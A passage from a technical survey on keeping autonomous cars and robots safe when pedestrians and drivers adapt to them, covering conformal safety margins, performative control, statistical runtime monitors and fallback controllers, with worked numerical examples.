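r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j, and (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) otherwise.

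The next table compares this rule, using κ = 0.5, with plain recalibration. Both start with a radius of 2 m. In the first kind of response, T(r) = 0.6 + 0.5r as before. In the second, T(r) = 1.8 − 0.5r, so pedestrians stray further from the prediction when the car passes closer. Each cell gives the radius deployed, then the radius needed.

| Update | First response, plain | First response, with margin | Second response, plain | Second response, with margin |
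|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60, needs 1.40 | 1.73, needs 1.47 | 0.80, needs 1.40 | 1.20, needs 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.40, needs 1.30 | 1.56, needs 1.38 | 1.40, needs 1.10 | 1.20, needs 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.30, needs 1.25 | 1.44, needs 1.32 | 1.10, needs 1.25 | 1.20, needs 1.20 |

Under the second response, plain recalibration also converges, but it alternates between unsafe and safe rounds. The margin prevents this even if the engineers don't know which response they face, but it slows progress under the first response.

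Under the safety theorem, each new policy keeps the required separation with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ in that round's data. The theorem assumes that the physical and human dynamics respond to changes at a bounded rate, that the planner can find a plan for the new radius, and that the starting radius is safe. If δ is 5% in every round, summing δ over 20 rounds gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance that misleading data affect at least one round, so a long series of updates needs a much smaller δ.

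The starting radius is a demanding assumption. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the car might use. If a pedestrian is standing 2 m from the lane, a radius that allows for them stepping out also covers the lane, so the car cannot pass. The car would have to start by stopping for everybody, which might itself teach pedestrians to step out.

Each round's recordings must also be made after people's behaviour has settled. Suppose a car uses a radius of 1 m, and pedestrians need 0.9 m in the first month but 1.1 m once they know the car. The 1 m radius would be certified on the first month's data and later become too small.

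### How far a policy may move in one update

Rearranging the inequality gives a limit on the size of an update:

‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ ≤ (r_{j+1} − q_j)/β.

If the new car will use a radius of 1.5 m and people currently need 0.9 m, there is a margin of 0.6 m. If a change of 1 m/s in the car's speed can shift a pedestrian by 2 m, the update may change the speed by at most 0.3 m/s. Going from 7 to 10 m/s would then take at least ten updates, with new recordings after each.

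The guarantee depends on β, and a provable value of β can be too large to be useful. The paper derives one from how fast differences grow at each time step. In its car-and-pedestrian simulation, a run has 50 steps of 0.1 s, and the pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly when the car is closer. As long as the two stay at least 0.8 m apart, one step can enlarge a difference in the pedestrian's position by up to 7.6%. Over 50 steps this compounds to a factor of 39, and the formula gives a β of about 190 m per m/s. If the car was already passing as close as allowed and the radius grows by a metre, the car's path has to move by at least a metre. Over the 5-second run, that takes a velocity change of at least 0.2 m/s. So κ would be at least 38, but the explicit rule requires it to be below 1.

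The paper allows engineers to estimate β from data instead. An estimate can be small enough to use, but the guarantee then assumes that people won't respond more strongly to the next update than they did to the updates in the data.

In this simulation, the target was 90% and each round had 1,000 runs. With the margin, the radius settled near 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate in every round. With plain recalibration, coverage was close to zero in the early rounds before recovering. Two versions that never updated their measurements kept a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to near zero. Leaving the predicted region didn't always mean a collision, because these pedestrians were moving away from the car.

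The other test flew one quadcopter among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal. Even the methods without a margin had no collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid one another, so the test provides little evidence about safety. It also used κ = 0.6, while the paper proves convergence only for κ below 1/3. The safety theorem doesn't need convergence, but the radius isn't guaranteed to settle at that κ.

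### Several classes of robot

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams in which each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors aren't independent. For this reason, the method gives each class one score per mission. If a class has five robots and one may exceed its margin, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors.

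For class c, the new margin must satisfy

r_c ≥ q_c + κ_c × (distance between the new and old margins of all classes).

The distance covers every class of robot because a drone's behaviour can change when the ground vehicles get a new margin. If no set of margins satisfies all the inequalities, the robots return to their initial margins. The coverage theorem holds after each update if the initial margins remain valid throughout. That condition could fail when people adapt, because a margin that was generous in the first year may be too small in the third.

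In a simulation of six drones sharing a load, the paper derives κ_c from the equations of motion as 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones. After five updates, at least 96% of missions met the requirement for each class, against a target of 90%. The heavy drones' margin had fallen only from 1.5 to 1.48 newtons.

In a second simulation, ground vehicles and drones moved in formation around obstacles, with κ_c of 9.4 and 10.3. At those values, a class can close less than a tenth of the gap between its margin and the measured requirement in one update. If the measurements show that a larger margin is needed, no solution exists, because each increase would require an even larger one, and the robots go back to the start. A less cautious version, with κ_c set to zero, fell below the target after its first update, and more of its robots hit obstacles.

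The researchers wrote the software for all the robots in these tests, so they can calculate or test its sensitivity, but nobody can do this for pedestrians.

Both papers use error rates around 10%, a thousand times the 0.01% failure rate in the passing-car example. To certify 0.01% with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150 million encounters using the formula for ᾱ. With the exact binomial calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use, they would need about 30,000, but they would have to collect those 30,000 again for every update.

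### Stable and optimal policies

The fixed points in these methods are examples of an idea from performative prediction. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of policy θ on a data point z, and D(θ), as before, the data that result from deploying it. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best response to the data it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ_stable).

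A performatively optimal policy has the lowest loss after people respond to it:

θ_opt = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ).

Suppose a car keeps a margin of θ metres, and pedestrians stray from the prediction by 0.6 + 0.5θ metres. The loss is the squared difference between these two distances, plus 0.2θ for lost time. The stable margin is 1.0 m. Pedestrians then stray by 1.1 m, and if they kept straying by that amount, no other margin would give a lower loss. The optimal margin is 0.8 m, because reducing the margin also makes pedestrians stray less. Moving from the stable margin to the optimal one lowers the loss from 0.21 to 0.20, but doubles the amount by which the margin falls short of the straying distance, from 0.1 to 0.2 m. The definitions of stable and optimal don't include a safety limit, so engineers have to add one.

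Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave the first analysis of stable policies for controllers. Control is harder than prediction because the effects of a response accumulate. If people respond to a policy in the first second, they alter the state from which every later second starts. The model is

x(t+1) = (A + Δ_t)x(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is a random disturbance and the distribution of Δ_t depends on the policy. The sensitivity ε_t limits how much this distribution changes, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the policy. A unique stable policy exists, and repeated re-optimisation reaches it, if

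Σ ε_t(ν_{t+1} + … + ν_T) < μ, summed over t from 0 to T − 1.

Each weight ν_i measures how strongly a disturbance affects the cost at step i, and μ measures how sharply the total cost rises around its minimum. More weights apply to an early response than to a late one.

In a stable system, where disturbances die out, it is enough for the sum of all the ε_t to be small. In an unstable one, disturbances grow by at least some factor ζ > 1 at each step, and meeting the condition requires

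ε_t < c/(ζ^(T−t) − 1)

for a constant c. With 60 steps and growth of 10% per step, the limit on the first step is about 3,000 times stricter than the limit on the last. People would have to be almost indifferent to the policy at the start.

Cai and colleagues tested this with a simulated investor whose trades affect ten stocks over 60 days. They used the same set of sensitivities in ascending, descending and random order. The order made no difference in the stable system, but only the ascending order converged in the unstable one.

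In the model, a policy can change how widely the dynamics vary but not their average. If pedestrians come to trust a car and walk faster on average, the theorem doesn't cover the change unless engineers know the new average and redesign the controller around it.

### Limiting the risk of every deployment

A stable policy may still be dangerous. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, aim directly at a limit on expected loss. Their controller has one setting λ, where a higher value is more cautious, and at the highest value the loss is zero. For a car, that would mean staying parked. Starting there, the method lowers λ in steps and accepts a new value only if

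measured loss at the new setting + sampling error + τ(λ_old − λ_new) ≤ α.

The method measures the loss by applying the new setting to people's behaviour under the old one. The last term guards against their response to the change. If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses, then with confidence 1 − δ every setting in the series keeps the expected loss below α. The confidence covers the whole series because the method divides δ among the largest number of rounds it might need. The final setting's expected loss is also within a chosen distance of α, so the system doesn't remain needlessly cautious.

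In the experiment, software approves some credit applicants automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss counts applicants whom the software approves but who later fall seriously behind on payments. Simulated applicants lower their apparent risk score by 0.3 whenever that gets them approved. The researchers estimated the sensitivity at no more than 1.38. Risk stayed below the limit of 0.3 when τ was at least 1.38, and also at some smaller values.

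Protecting against rare, severe losses requires a larger guard, τ. If engineers limit the average of the worst 10% of losses instead of the overall average, Li and colleagues require τ to be ten times the sensitivity. By the same formula, limiting the average of the worst 0.01% would require τ to be 10,000 times the sensitivity, so each step could be only a tiny fraction as large.

Small steps mean many deployments, and each one exposes people to a policy that engineers have never tried on them. In the credit experiment, the method could need up to 34 rounds even with unlimited data in each, and sampling error raises that limit. Cai and colleagues also offer a method that adjusts the policy slightly after every run, without solving the whole problem again. The bound on its squared distance from the stable policy is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so halving the bound on the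 distance takes about four times as many runs. To reduce the burden, Cherenson and Panagou propose reusing recordings from earlier margins, which the present method discards. They also want guarantees that hold when engineers decide when to update after seeing the data, a problem that calls for sequential tests.

### When behaviour jumps

The safety margins and convergence results all require that a small change in policy causes a small change in behaviour. In the recurring example, stepping out becomes worthwhile once the car's failure rate falls below 0.1%. Suppose an update lowers the rate from 0.11% to 0.09%. A perfectly rational pedestrian who used to wait 2 m from the lane now walks into it, so a change of 0.02 percentage points has moved them by at least 2 m, or 100 m per percentage point. An update from 0.101% to 0.099% moves them just as far with a tenth of the change, or 1,000 m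 per percentage point. This ratio grows without limit as the two rates get closer to 0.1%, so no constant β can bound it.

A crowd's average response is smoother than one person's because people value time and risk differently. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0.05% and 0.15%, lowering the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points within that range would lead another 10% to step out. The average response then has a finite sensitivity, which performative risk control needs. In its simulation, each applicant also responds abruptly, but the applicants' scores are spread out, so a small change in the threshold affects only a few of them.

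This doesn't help Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, whose bound compares the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two policies. That pedestrian still jumps.

A safety radius can jump even when the crowd's behaviour changes smoothly. Suppose the prediction is off by 0.2 m for pedestrians who wait and by 2 m for those who step out, and engineers accept a 10% chance that the error exceeds the radius. The radius is 0.2 m if 9% of pedestrians step out, but 2 m if 11% do. The average error has grown by less than 4 cm, while the radius has grown by 1.8 m, 50 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the two percentages approach 10% from either side, so no finite constant L_CP exists. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but those assumptions would have to exclude a population split between waiting and stepping out.

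Engineers may not be able to tell from past data that the next update could cross the threshold at which pedestrians change their behaviour. If earlier updates took the failure rate from 5% to 1% and then to 0.2%, rational pedestrians would have barely responded, and engineers would have estimated a sensitivity near zero.

Where engineers can work out people's payoffs, they can check for a threshold between the old policy and the new one before deploying it. If they find one, the old recordings can't support the new radius, however small the update. They then have to go back to a radius that is safe without those recordings. For a pedestrian beside the lane, this means the vehicle has to stop until the engineers have new recordings.

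## Runtime monitors for behavioural assumptions

Recordings show how people behaved when they were recorded, but people may change again a week later. A runtime monitor is a program on board the car that can keep checking the assumption during driving. It takes in observations one at a time, updates a small amount of stored history, and outputs a verdict, usually "violated" or "no violation so far". To check that a pedestrian enters the lane at no more than 1 m/s, the monitor would estimate the pedestrian's speed from successive positions and raise an alarm if it exceeded that limit.

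### What finite observation can decide

A monitor has only a finite record to work from. It can detect that a safety property has failed, but *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that a monitor can never confirm that the property will hold forever. A monitor can confirm a co-safety property, such as "the car eventually gets through", but can never rule it out.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a property as monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. Many GR(1) assumptions, such as "the crossing keeps becoming clear", are not monitorable in this sense. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "infinitely often" as an example of a property that is neither safety nor co-safety. However long the crossing has been blocked, or however often it has cleared, a monitor cannot determine whether it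 will keep clearing. Likewise, the adaptive vacuum-cleaning robot's observations cannot establish which doors will keep opening.

Engineers can use knowledge of the system to rewrite the property so that a monitor can detect violations. For example, if traffic lights clear the crossing every 90 seconds, engineers can add that deadline to "keeps becoming clear", and a single wait of more than 90 seconds would refute the property. Without the lights, the deadline would be a new assumption about people.

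Other assumptions concern things that no sensor records. When a car slows for a pedestrian, there is no record of whether the pedestrian would have waited if the car had kept going. A monitor also can't observe payoffs, so it can't check directly that people are playing an equilibrium. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), engineers have to specify which variables and events a monitor can observe, how much history it keeps, how it represents uncertainty, and when it can soundly detect a violation. For assumptions about people, the monitor usually checks a consequence of the assumption that can be observed in positions and speeds.

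### Monitors derived from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, check whether the verified model could have produced the motion that the sensors recorded. As long as it could, the safety proof applies. They point out that monitoring the safety property itself, for example by checking that the distance to the pedestrian is above zero, detects a collision only after it has happened.

Engineers first prove the model safe in differential dynamic logic, a relative of the game logic for control envelopes. ModelPlex then takes the statement "the model can go from state x to state x⁺" and simplifies it with a theorem prover. Whatever the prover can't establish in advance becomes a formula that the monitor evaluates on real readings. In the paper's example, a controller sets the flow f into or out of a water tank, at up to 1 litre per second, and must act at least every ε seconds. With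 x for the water level, m for the maximum level and t for the time since the last action, the monitor checks that

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

For each pair of successive readings, the monitor checks that the flow is within its limits and too small to overfill the tank before the next action, that the level has changed by exactly the amount that flowed, and that the controller acted on time. If the run starts in an allowed state and every pair passes, all the states in those readings are safe.

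ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the valves or brakes, and replaces any that the verified controller could not have chosen. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes using such a check as a shield around a learning agent. A third kind, the prediction monitor, tests whether a command would stay safe if the surroundings deviated from the model, up to a stated limit, before the next reading. For pedestrians, that limit is an assumption about their behaviour.

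Mitsch and Platzer list unrealistic assumptions about other agents among the reasons why a real system may depart from its model. For the passing car, let y be the pedestrian's distance from the lane in metres. If the pedestrian moves towards the lane at no more than 1 m/s, the monitor's condition is

y − t⁺ ≤ y⁺ ≤ y.

If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 s, a pedestrian 2 m away must still be at least 1.9 m away at the next reading. Somebody approaching at 1.4 m/s would be 1.86 m away and set off the alarm at once.

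Real sensors are less exact. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, allow each reading to be wrong by up to Δ, and accept a pair of readings if some pair of true values within that error fits the model. If Δ is 5 cm, the monitor accepts a second reading as low as 1.8 m, which implies a speed of 2 m/s, so it may never detect a steady speed of 1.4 m/s. Over n steps, the true value can drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm, and the safety proof has to allow for all of this drift. With the same Δ, it can reach 60 cm after five steps.

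Keeping a history makes the check stricter. The monitor stores upper and lower bounds on the true position and tightens them with each reading. It would detect the 1.4 m/s walker after 0.3 s if the readings were exact, and after 0.6 s at the latest.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tested a hand-built version of ModelPlex on Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The monitor checked recordings of simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, divided into about 2,700 stretches in one simulator and 2,000 in another. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car met every condition and reached its target point in 84% of stretches in the first simulator and 77% in the second. It never missed the target when it met every condition. False alarms were rare, with the car breaking a condition but still reaching the target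 in about 1% of stretches. These results are evidence that the method works on practical software, but they leave open how well it works for assumptions about people, because the conditions cover only the car's own motion.

Besides monitoring, engineers can correct the car's commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated cruise-control example in which a program delays one command to accelerate, cancels another, and inserts a command to slow down, which keeps the car more than 10 m behind the one in front. The example assumes that the car in front stays at 50 km/h. If its driver braked, the correction might come too late, and a program in the following car cannot control what that driver does.

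### Trusting a driver model only while it fits

To keep the car from freezing, Tian and colleagues adjust the limits on people's actions to the driver the car is meeting. They assume that this driver is either a leader, who expects the robot car to make room, or a follower, who adapts to the robot car's plan. The driver's reward R_H combines speed, comfort, progress, staying on the intended path and avoiding collisions, with weights estimated from recorded driving. A follower chooses the sequence of actions u_H with probability

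P(u_H | u_R, β) = exp(β R_H(u_H, u_R)) / Z,

where u_R is the robot car's plan and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a leader, the robot car's best response to u_H takes the place of u_R. The rationality parameter β works like λ in the model of pedestrians who make errors. At zero, every sequence of actions is equally probable, and at high values the driver almost always chooses the best one.

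The monitor doesn't know the driver's role or β. It considers both roles with β at 0.1, 1 or 20, six combinations in all, and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule:

new belief(role, β) ∝ P(observed driving | role, β) × old belief(role, β).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver is either a rational follower or erratic, and the monitor initially assigns each a probability of 50%. A rational follower slows down with probability 60% and keeps the same speed with probability 1%, while an erratic driver does each with probability 20%. The probability that the driver is a rational follower then rises from 50% to 75% if the driver slows down, or falls from 50% to about 5% if the driver keeps the same speed.

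The monitor then averages the six predictions, weighted by belief, and discards any sequence of actions with a probability of 0.001 or less. The largest and smallest accelerations and turning rates in the remaining sequences become the limits on the adversary in the reachability game. Tighter limits give a smaller backward reachable tube, so the safety controller takes over less often. When the driver takes actions to which the model assigns low probability, belief shifts to the lowest β. Few sequences are then improbable enough to discard, and the tube grows back to its full size.

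Some simulated drivers followed the model, some followed it with errors, and some were distracted and ignored the robot car. The table gives the average number of time steps in which the safety controller overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adjusted tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adjusted tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
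| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

When drivers followed the model, the robot car's own reward was 28% higher at the roundabout and 24% higher on the highway than with the full tube. There were no collisions, but each figure comes from only 20 runs, and 20 collision-free runs rule out only collision rates above 14% with 95% confidence.

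Both parts of the method were necessary. Without β, the monitor always relied fully on the driver model, and the robot car collided with distracted drivers in 25% of runs. With β but a model in which people ignore the robot car, the safety controller intervened about as often as with the full tube.

They also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adjusted tube was much smaller than the full one and flagged fewer of these interactions as unsafe, though it still flagged some that the drivers had handled without trouble. A replay can't show adaptation, since the recorded drivers were responding to another human and could not react to the robot car.

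The guarantee is weakest while the tube is narrowed because the driver has been giving way. If the driver suddenly stops giving way, the car may already be inside the full tube when the monitor restores it, and what the car can still do then depends on the fallback controller. The method also does not bound how often the monitor wrongly narrows the tube.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) continues this line of work with reachable sets learned while driving. Faster computation may also help. Tian and colleagues looked up each tube in a precomputed bank. Weekly and Bayen's solver could recompute the tube during the drive if someone extended the solver from four variables to the five that this driver model needs. Other researchers have studied when a monitor has enough statistical evidence to reject a model.

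### Testing a rate

One pedestrian entering at 1.4 m/s disproves the assumption that nobody enters faster than 1 m/s. Engineers may prefer an assumption that tolerates exceptions, such as "at most 1% of standing pedestrians enter faster than 1 m/s", with a certificate that allows for that 1%. No single encounter can disprove this assumption. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every encounter is unreliable, because if the true rate is exactly 1%, the test will almost certainly give a false alarm eventually.

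Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method known as testing by betting. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, like a gambler's money, and bets against the assumption at every encounter. Let z be 1 if the pedestrian enters too fast and 0 otherwise. The score M changes by the rule

M_new = M_old × (1 + λ(z − 0.01)),

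where λ is now the size of the bet. With λ at about 4.04, each fast entry multiplies the score by 5, and every other encounter multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100.

If the chance of a fast entry is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95/0.99 = 1,

and if the chance is lower, the average is below 1. The bet is therefore fair at best. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs.

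This remains true when people adapt by learning from earlier encounters, copying one another or changing their habits every week, as long as the chance of a fast entry at the next encounter, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 1%. This condition is stricter than requiring an average of 1%. If one child running across makes it likely that the next two will follow, that chance has exceeded 1%, and three fast entries in a row can take the score from 1 to 125.

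The 1% limit on false alarms also depends on accurate sensors. If the sensors misread one slow walker in a hundred as fast, the recorded rate of fast walkers can reach 2% while the true rate stays within 1%, and the limit no longer applies.

How quickly the test detects a violation depends on how the logarithm of the score grows. At a true rate of 5%, it grows by an average of

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

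per encounter. Reaching ln 100, about 4.61, takes about 110 encounters, or 125 if one allows for the last fast entry usually taking the score well past 100. At a true rate of 2%, the logarithm falls on average, so the test tends never to fire. The chance that it ever does is at most 29%.

Engineers can tune the test to a 2% rate by using multipliers of 2 and 0.98/0.99. It then detects that rate in about 1,180 encounters, again ignoring the overshoot, but needs about 180 to detect a rate of 5%. They can also run both tests and raise an alarm when the average of the two scores reaches 100. This keeps the 1% bound on false alarms and detects a 5% rate in at most about 130 encounters and a 2% rate in at most about 1,350. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, similarly average over a range of bets. They tested this method on 925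 monitoring problems, where it generally detected errors sooner than existing monitors.

A single score can hide a local problem. In one of Kurečka and colleagues' examples, an agent's assumed chance of moving as intended is 65% to 85%. Wind raises the true figure to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. An agent that moves equally often in both directions succeeds 75% of the time overall, which is within the assumed range. Likewise, if 5% of pedestrians enter too fast at one crossing with a tenth of the traffic, and 0.5% do so elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.95% and a pooled test would miss the problem. Ten crossings could each have a separate test with an alarm threshold of 1,000, which keeps the total false-alarm chance within 1%. The test at the bad crossing would then need about 170 encounters there to raise an alarm. Kurečka and colleagues instead let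 the bets depend on features such as location, so that one monitor can combine evidence from similar situations.

The score falls while people behave well, so a later change takes longer to detect. After 1,000 encounters at a rate of 1%, the score is typically around 0.00000000002. If the rate then rises to 5%, the test needs about 710 more encounters to raise an alarm instead of 110. People usually adapt only after some experience of the car, so this delay is likely in practice. One remedy is to start a new test every 100 encounters and raise an alarm if the kth test's score reaches 100k(k + 1). The false-alarm chances still add up to at most 1%, and the test that starts after 1,000 encounters needs only about 230 more to raise an alarm.

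Researchers have begun to use similar tests on certificates as well as assumptions. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives a method for finding evidence that a probabilistic certificate doesn't hold on the real system. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) covers certificates learned from data, which may be wrong in some states. Evidence builds up in such a test when small violations persist, but isolated ones have little lasting effect.

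### How much harm can happen without an alarm

All these monitors detect what people do, but not why they do it. They raise no alarm while conduct stays within the tolerance, and a long record of good conduct doesn't guarantee that it will continue. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour fairly well when it has a stable cause, such as how fast a person can walk. But strategic participants do what benefits them, and a software update or a new fine can change that overnight. Tian and colleagues' monitor infers a driver's role and rationality from recent driving, but the driver can act differently at the next junction.

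If the monitor has raised no alarm, that limits how far people can have broken the assumption, but it doesn't prove that they will keep it. In the sequential test, k fast entries in n encounters leave the score at 5ᵏ × (0.95/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Without an alarm, the score is below 100, so k is less than about 2.8 + 0.025n. This bound is arithmetic, so it holds regardless of people's motives or the order of the fast entries.

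| Encounters so far | Most fast entries without an alarm, test tuned to 5% | Most fast entries without an alarm, test tuned to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 252 | 150 |

The assumption allows an average of 10 fast entries per 1,000 encounters, so the first test can miss 27, almost three times that number. Engineers also need to know how dangerous each fast entry can be to turn the count into a limit on harm. For the passing car, all 27 could fall in the half-second when a fast entry is dangerous, so a limit based on the usual timing would add another behavioural assumption.

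The method of Timans and colleagues allows z to be any loss between 0 and 1, so engineers can score each encounter by how close it came to a collision. The same formula then limits the total loss that can build up without an alarm. But if engineers count only the most dangerous events, the monitor can't raise an alarm until some of those events have happened. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01% and the true rate rises to 0.1%. A test tuned to that rise needs about 3,300 encounters, and three dangerous events will typically happen before the alarm. Counting fast entries gives an earlier warning but a looser limit on harm.

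## Switching to a safe controller

An alarm from a runtime monitor protects people only if the car can still respond effectively. Engineers usually design the car to switch to a fallback controller, a simpler program that they have verified. Whether this works depends on where the car is and what people are doing when the fallback starts to act.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, Simplex, has three parts, which *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module. The advanced controller drives well, but nobody has verified it, often because it is a neural network. The baseline controller is the fallback. The decision module checks the state of the car and its surroundings and chooses which controller to use. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri,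 2026), the baseline takes over when safety conditions are threatened. Designs of this kind are called runtime assurance. They are attractive because the safety proof needs to cover only the baseline controller and the switching rule.

To derive the rule, let S be the set of states from which the baseline controller avoids a collision whatever allowed actions participants take. Suppose the decision module checks the state every Δ seconds, and that detecting a problem, switching and applying the brakes takes δ seconds. If the module leaves the advanced controller in charge now, its next chance to switch comes Δ seconds later, and the baseline's first action takes effect δ seconds after that. The advanced controller could do anything in the meantime. The module may therefore leave it in charge only if

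every state reachable within Δ + δ seconds, for any u and any w in W, lies in S.

Otherwise it must switch at once. The switch is in time because the condition held at the previous check, so the car is still in S when the baseline takes over. The only other requirement is that the condition holds at the start.

Engineers have to compute S for the fallback they will install. As in the worst-case calculation, a car 12 m from a walker's path at 10 m/s has to hold its speed, not brake. If the fallback can only brake, the car has to begin switching at least 15 m away from anyone standing near the lane, and it will never pass them. A fallback that can brake or hold its speed lets the car pass.

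### An alarm that is correct and too late

Switching to the fallback only when somebody exceeds the passing car's 1 m/s limit on pedestrians may be too late. Suppose the car is 10 m away at 10 m/s when a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane starts to run at 2.5 m/s. The monitor raises the alarm at once, but the brakes act only after the car's usual reaction time of 0.5 s.

| Time since the pedestrian started | Car | Pedestrian |
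|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m from the path, at 10 m/s | 2 m from the lane |
| 0.5 s | 5 m from the path, brakes begin to act | 0.75 m from the lane |
| 0.8 s | 2.2 m from the path, at 8.5 m/s | enters the lane |
| 1.09 s | reaches the path at 7.1 m/s | 0.7 m into the lane |

The alarm is correct, but it only lowers the impact speed from 10 m/s to about 7 m/s. A faster monitor would help only a little. With no delay, a car 10 m from the path would stop just as it reached the path, but a car between 3.5 m and 10 m away would still be unsafe.

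S depends on what people are assumed to do. The car was in a safe state as long as pedestrians kept to 1 m/s. Once somebody runs, the relevant set is S⁺, the states from which the fallback is safe against anything a person can physically do. The car had left S⁺ before the pedestrian moved. A car that always stayed inside S⁺, with time to switch, would not need the 1 m/s limit to be safe.

One option is to rely on the limit only where people would survive if it were violated. A runner enters the lane 0.8 s after starting, when the brakes have acted for 0.3 s and slowed the car by 1.5 m/s. The front of a braking car therefore hits a runner at no more than the car's original speed minus 1.5 m/s. That is 8.5 m/s for a car travelling at 10 m/s, and 1.5 m/s, a slow walk, for one travelling at 3 m/s. If engineers accept an impact at walking pace, they can rely on the limit when the car is travelling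 at 3 m/s but not at 10 m/s. The runner might still collide with the side of the car.

The other option is to monitor the assumption across many encounters and drive more slowly in later ones, which means accepting some harm before the car slows down. The sequential test tuned to a 5% rate of fast entries needs about 125 encounters to detect that rate, and about six people enter too fast in that time. Suppose all six run at 2.5 m/s, and each starts when the car is at a random point in its last 100 m of approach. The unsafe stretch covers 11.5 of those metres, so the expected number of collisions before the alarm is about 0.7. If a whole fleet shares its data, the alarm comes sooner, but the expected number of collisions before it stays the same.

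### Giving up only part of the task

Some broken assumptions threaten progress rather than safety, such as when a door jams in the vacuum-cleaning robot's home. Krishna and colleagues give that robot a library of fallback strategies, one for every subset of the assumptions. For three doors there are eight strategies, and each cleans as many rooms as possible when only the doors in its subset keep opening. No strategy may succeed by blocking a door. Computing the library takes time exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. The direct alternative, computing a single strategy that handles every combination, takes doubly exponential time.

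The robot then has to estimate which assumptions hold. Since no finite record can settle whether a door will keep opening, the monitor gives a score w between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The score starts at 1 and returns to 1 whenever the door is open. At every other step it shrinks:

w_new = (1 − α) × w_old.

Each time the door is open, the monitor also multiplies α by a number λ below 1, so the score falls more slowly afterwards. If the door keeps opening and the gaps between openings never exceed some fixed length, the score tends to 1. If the door eventually stays shut, the score tends to 0.

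At every step, the software converts the scores into a probability for each subset and uses those probabilities to pick a strategy at random. A subset gets a high probability if its lowest-scoring door scores much higher than every door outside the subset. With two doors whose scores are 0.9 and 0.2 after 1,000 steps, the robot would use the strategy for "only the first door opens" about 80% of the time and the strategy for both doors about 16% of the time.

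Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this mixture settles on the strategy for the assumptions that hold. The robot then meets as many guarantees as it still can, given any irreversible choices it made earlier. They tested the method on 12 small problems with two or three assumptions each. On average, it took between 72 and 274 steps for the probability of the right strategy to reach 99% and stay above it. The prototype solved every problem within an hour, while the direct method ran out of time on one.

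In those tests, the simulated environment behaved arbitrarily for a while and then settled into a fixed pattern. As with the sequential test, a change is much harder to detect after a long period of good behavior, here because each opening makes the score fall more slowly if the door later jams. With the settings from the experiments (α starting at 0.5 and λ at 0.9), the score of a door that jams after 10 openings halves within 4 steps. Halving takes about 270 steps after 50 openings and about 52,000 after 100.

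### When people's choices depend on the strategy

A more basic limitation of the convergence theorem is that it assumes the controller's strategy doesn't affect which assumptions the environment satisfies. A coin game from Krishna and colleagues illustrates how strategic participants break this premise.

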